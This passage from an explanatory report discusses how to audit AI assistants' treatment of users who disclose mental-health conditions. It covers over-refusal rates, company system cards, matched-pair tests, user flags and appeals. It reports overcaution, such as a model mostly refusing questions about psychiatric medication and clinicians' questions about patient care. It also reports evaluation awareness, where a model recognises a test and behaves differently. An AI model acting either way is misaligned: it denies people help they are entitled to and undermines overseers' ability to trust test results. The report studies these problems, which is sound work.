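The last test is a useful way to measure recovery. It uses conversations that users shared as feedback, and the new model has to continue from an older model's replies as if they were its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

It is also good practice to publish a model's over-refusal rate, which is how often it declines harmless requests, but the rate depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in 1,000 of Anthropic's harmless requests and more than a quarter of Yildirim's, which were harmless agent tasks modelled on malicious ones. Both figures are correct, but neither is the rate an ordinary user would experience. Anthropic's multi-turn score counts both refusing too much and revealing too much as failures,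 so the 14% of scenarios that Opus 4.5 failed could be mostly one or the other.

Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt that helps guide Claude's responses in the company's own apps. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that responses about suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects, and that changes to the prompt had largely dealt with these and other problems. A developer who builds an app on the same model doesn't automatically get that prompt, so auditors should test both the model alone and the finished product.

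### The newest reports, and what is missing

More recent system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show both gains and losses. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model but gives overly long and detailed answers in some conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic reports in its September card for Mythos 5.1 that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

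Outside testing can show which users a model still refuses. *HealthBench-Psych* found that Opus 5 refused only 10 of 610 mental health conversations (1.6%), but most of those refusals were of questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. Fable 5 refused three, all related to brain diseases such as Alzheimer's. An average over-refusal rate would not show that Opus 5's mistakes fall mainly on people who take psychiatric drugs or treat those who do.

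OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. The system card's passage on resisting misuse says OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The passage doesn't link these flags to mental health, but as with a policy based on mental state, the answer depends on a judgement about the user. The overview doesn't explain how users get flagged or whether they can find out that they have been.

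The card also reports that evaluation awareness limits some of its tests of the model's behaviour, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The same could happen with a matched pair. Yildirim's experiment, for example, used a short biography followed by "Here is what I want you to do", which doesn't look much like something a real person would write.

None of these company results compares the same request with and without a psychiatric disclosure. The contents page of a recent Anthropic system card lists mental health tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and bias tests on politics, elections and a standard set of questions about stereotypes. A company could add this comparison for very little money. The results also leave out the number of false alarms per user, how long a flag lasts, how many answers the assistant withheld, and what happened to the people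 who didn't get those answers.

### Who should do the checking

Outside researchers can also run the grid, and they have less reason than the company to choose requests that make the assistant look good. But they can't see real traffic, and a test through the developer interface may bypass the memory, classifiers and notes that affect users of the consumer app. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a proposed auditing framework with four levels of assurance, based on deep access to a company's systems and continuous monitoring. They also found that companies still had no shared benchmarks for suicide and self-harm, partly because legal worries and competition discourage companies from sharing information.

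A sensible division of work would have outsiders design and run the matched pairs, keeping some secret so that the company can't train its model on them. The company would sample its traffic, and an independent auditor would check the method and some of the judgements. Auditors should repeat the grid at every release, because behaviour can change sharply between versions. On the five suicide questions that clinicians rated as high risk, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. Auditors should also keep the old results because, as Flathers and colleagues point out, companies often withdraw models, after which nobody can repeat the test.

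California's SB 243 will require a count of crisis referrals, but that count alone can't show whether a policy works, because it rises both when detection improves and when false alarms increase. Lawmakers could make it much more informative by also requiring the estimated share of false alarms, the number of answers withheld because of signs of the user's mental state, and the number of appeals and how many succeeded.

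Users can appeal a decision only if they know about it. For a single refusal, a sentence in the reply is enough, and the user can respond there. Users should be able to see and correct any stored note or flag that changes later answers, and to ask a person to review it. Account bans need a formal appeal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that human reviewers may ban users who are planning to harm others. Some of the people those reviewers suspect will only be writing fiction. Companies can reasonably delay telling a user about a flag when the notice could endanger a potential victim, but they should set a limit on the delay.

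Appeals also provide evidence about false alarms, but they give a biased estimate of how common those are. Someone in the middle of an episode may angrily appeal a correct flag, while someone who feels ashamed may not appeal a mistaken one. A company that doesn't tell users about flags will receive hardly any appeals, and it shouldn't present that as a sign of accuracy.

### Checking for unequal treatment without collecting diagnoses

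An auditor has to know which users have schizophrenia to find out whether an assistant wrongly flags them more often than others. A company shouldn't ask everyone for their medical history just to run this test. Guessing diagnoses from people's chats would also invade their privacy, and repeat the guesswork that the audit is supposed to check.

A panel of volunteers could partly solve this problem. They would tell a university or another independent body about their diagnosis, use the assistant as usual, and let the researchers see when the system flagged them. The company wouldn't need to learn who has which condition. Stamatis and colleagues obtained explicit consent from users and approval from an ethics board for their audit, so research on real conversations is feasible. But the people who most distrust the company are unlikely to volunteer, and those who do volunteer may write more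 carefully because they know someone is watching.

Synthetic users avoid the privacy problem, and testers can create as many as they need. But their messages reflect what the tester, or another language model, imagines a person with schizophrenia would write. To address this, volunteers could donate some of their real messages. An auditor could delete the sentence that mentions a diagnosis, send both versions to the model, and compare the answers. This would produce matched pairs in people's own words, although it would leave out anyone who has already stopped using the assistant.
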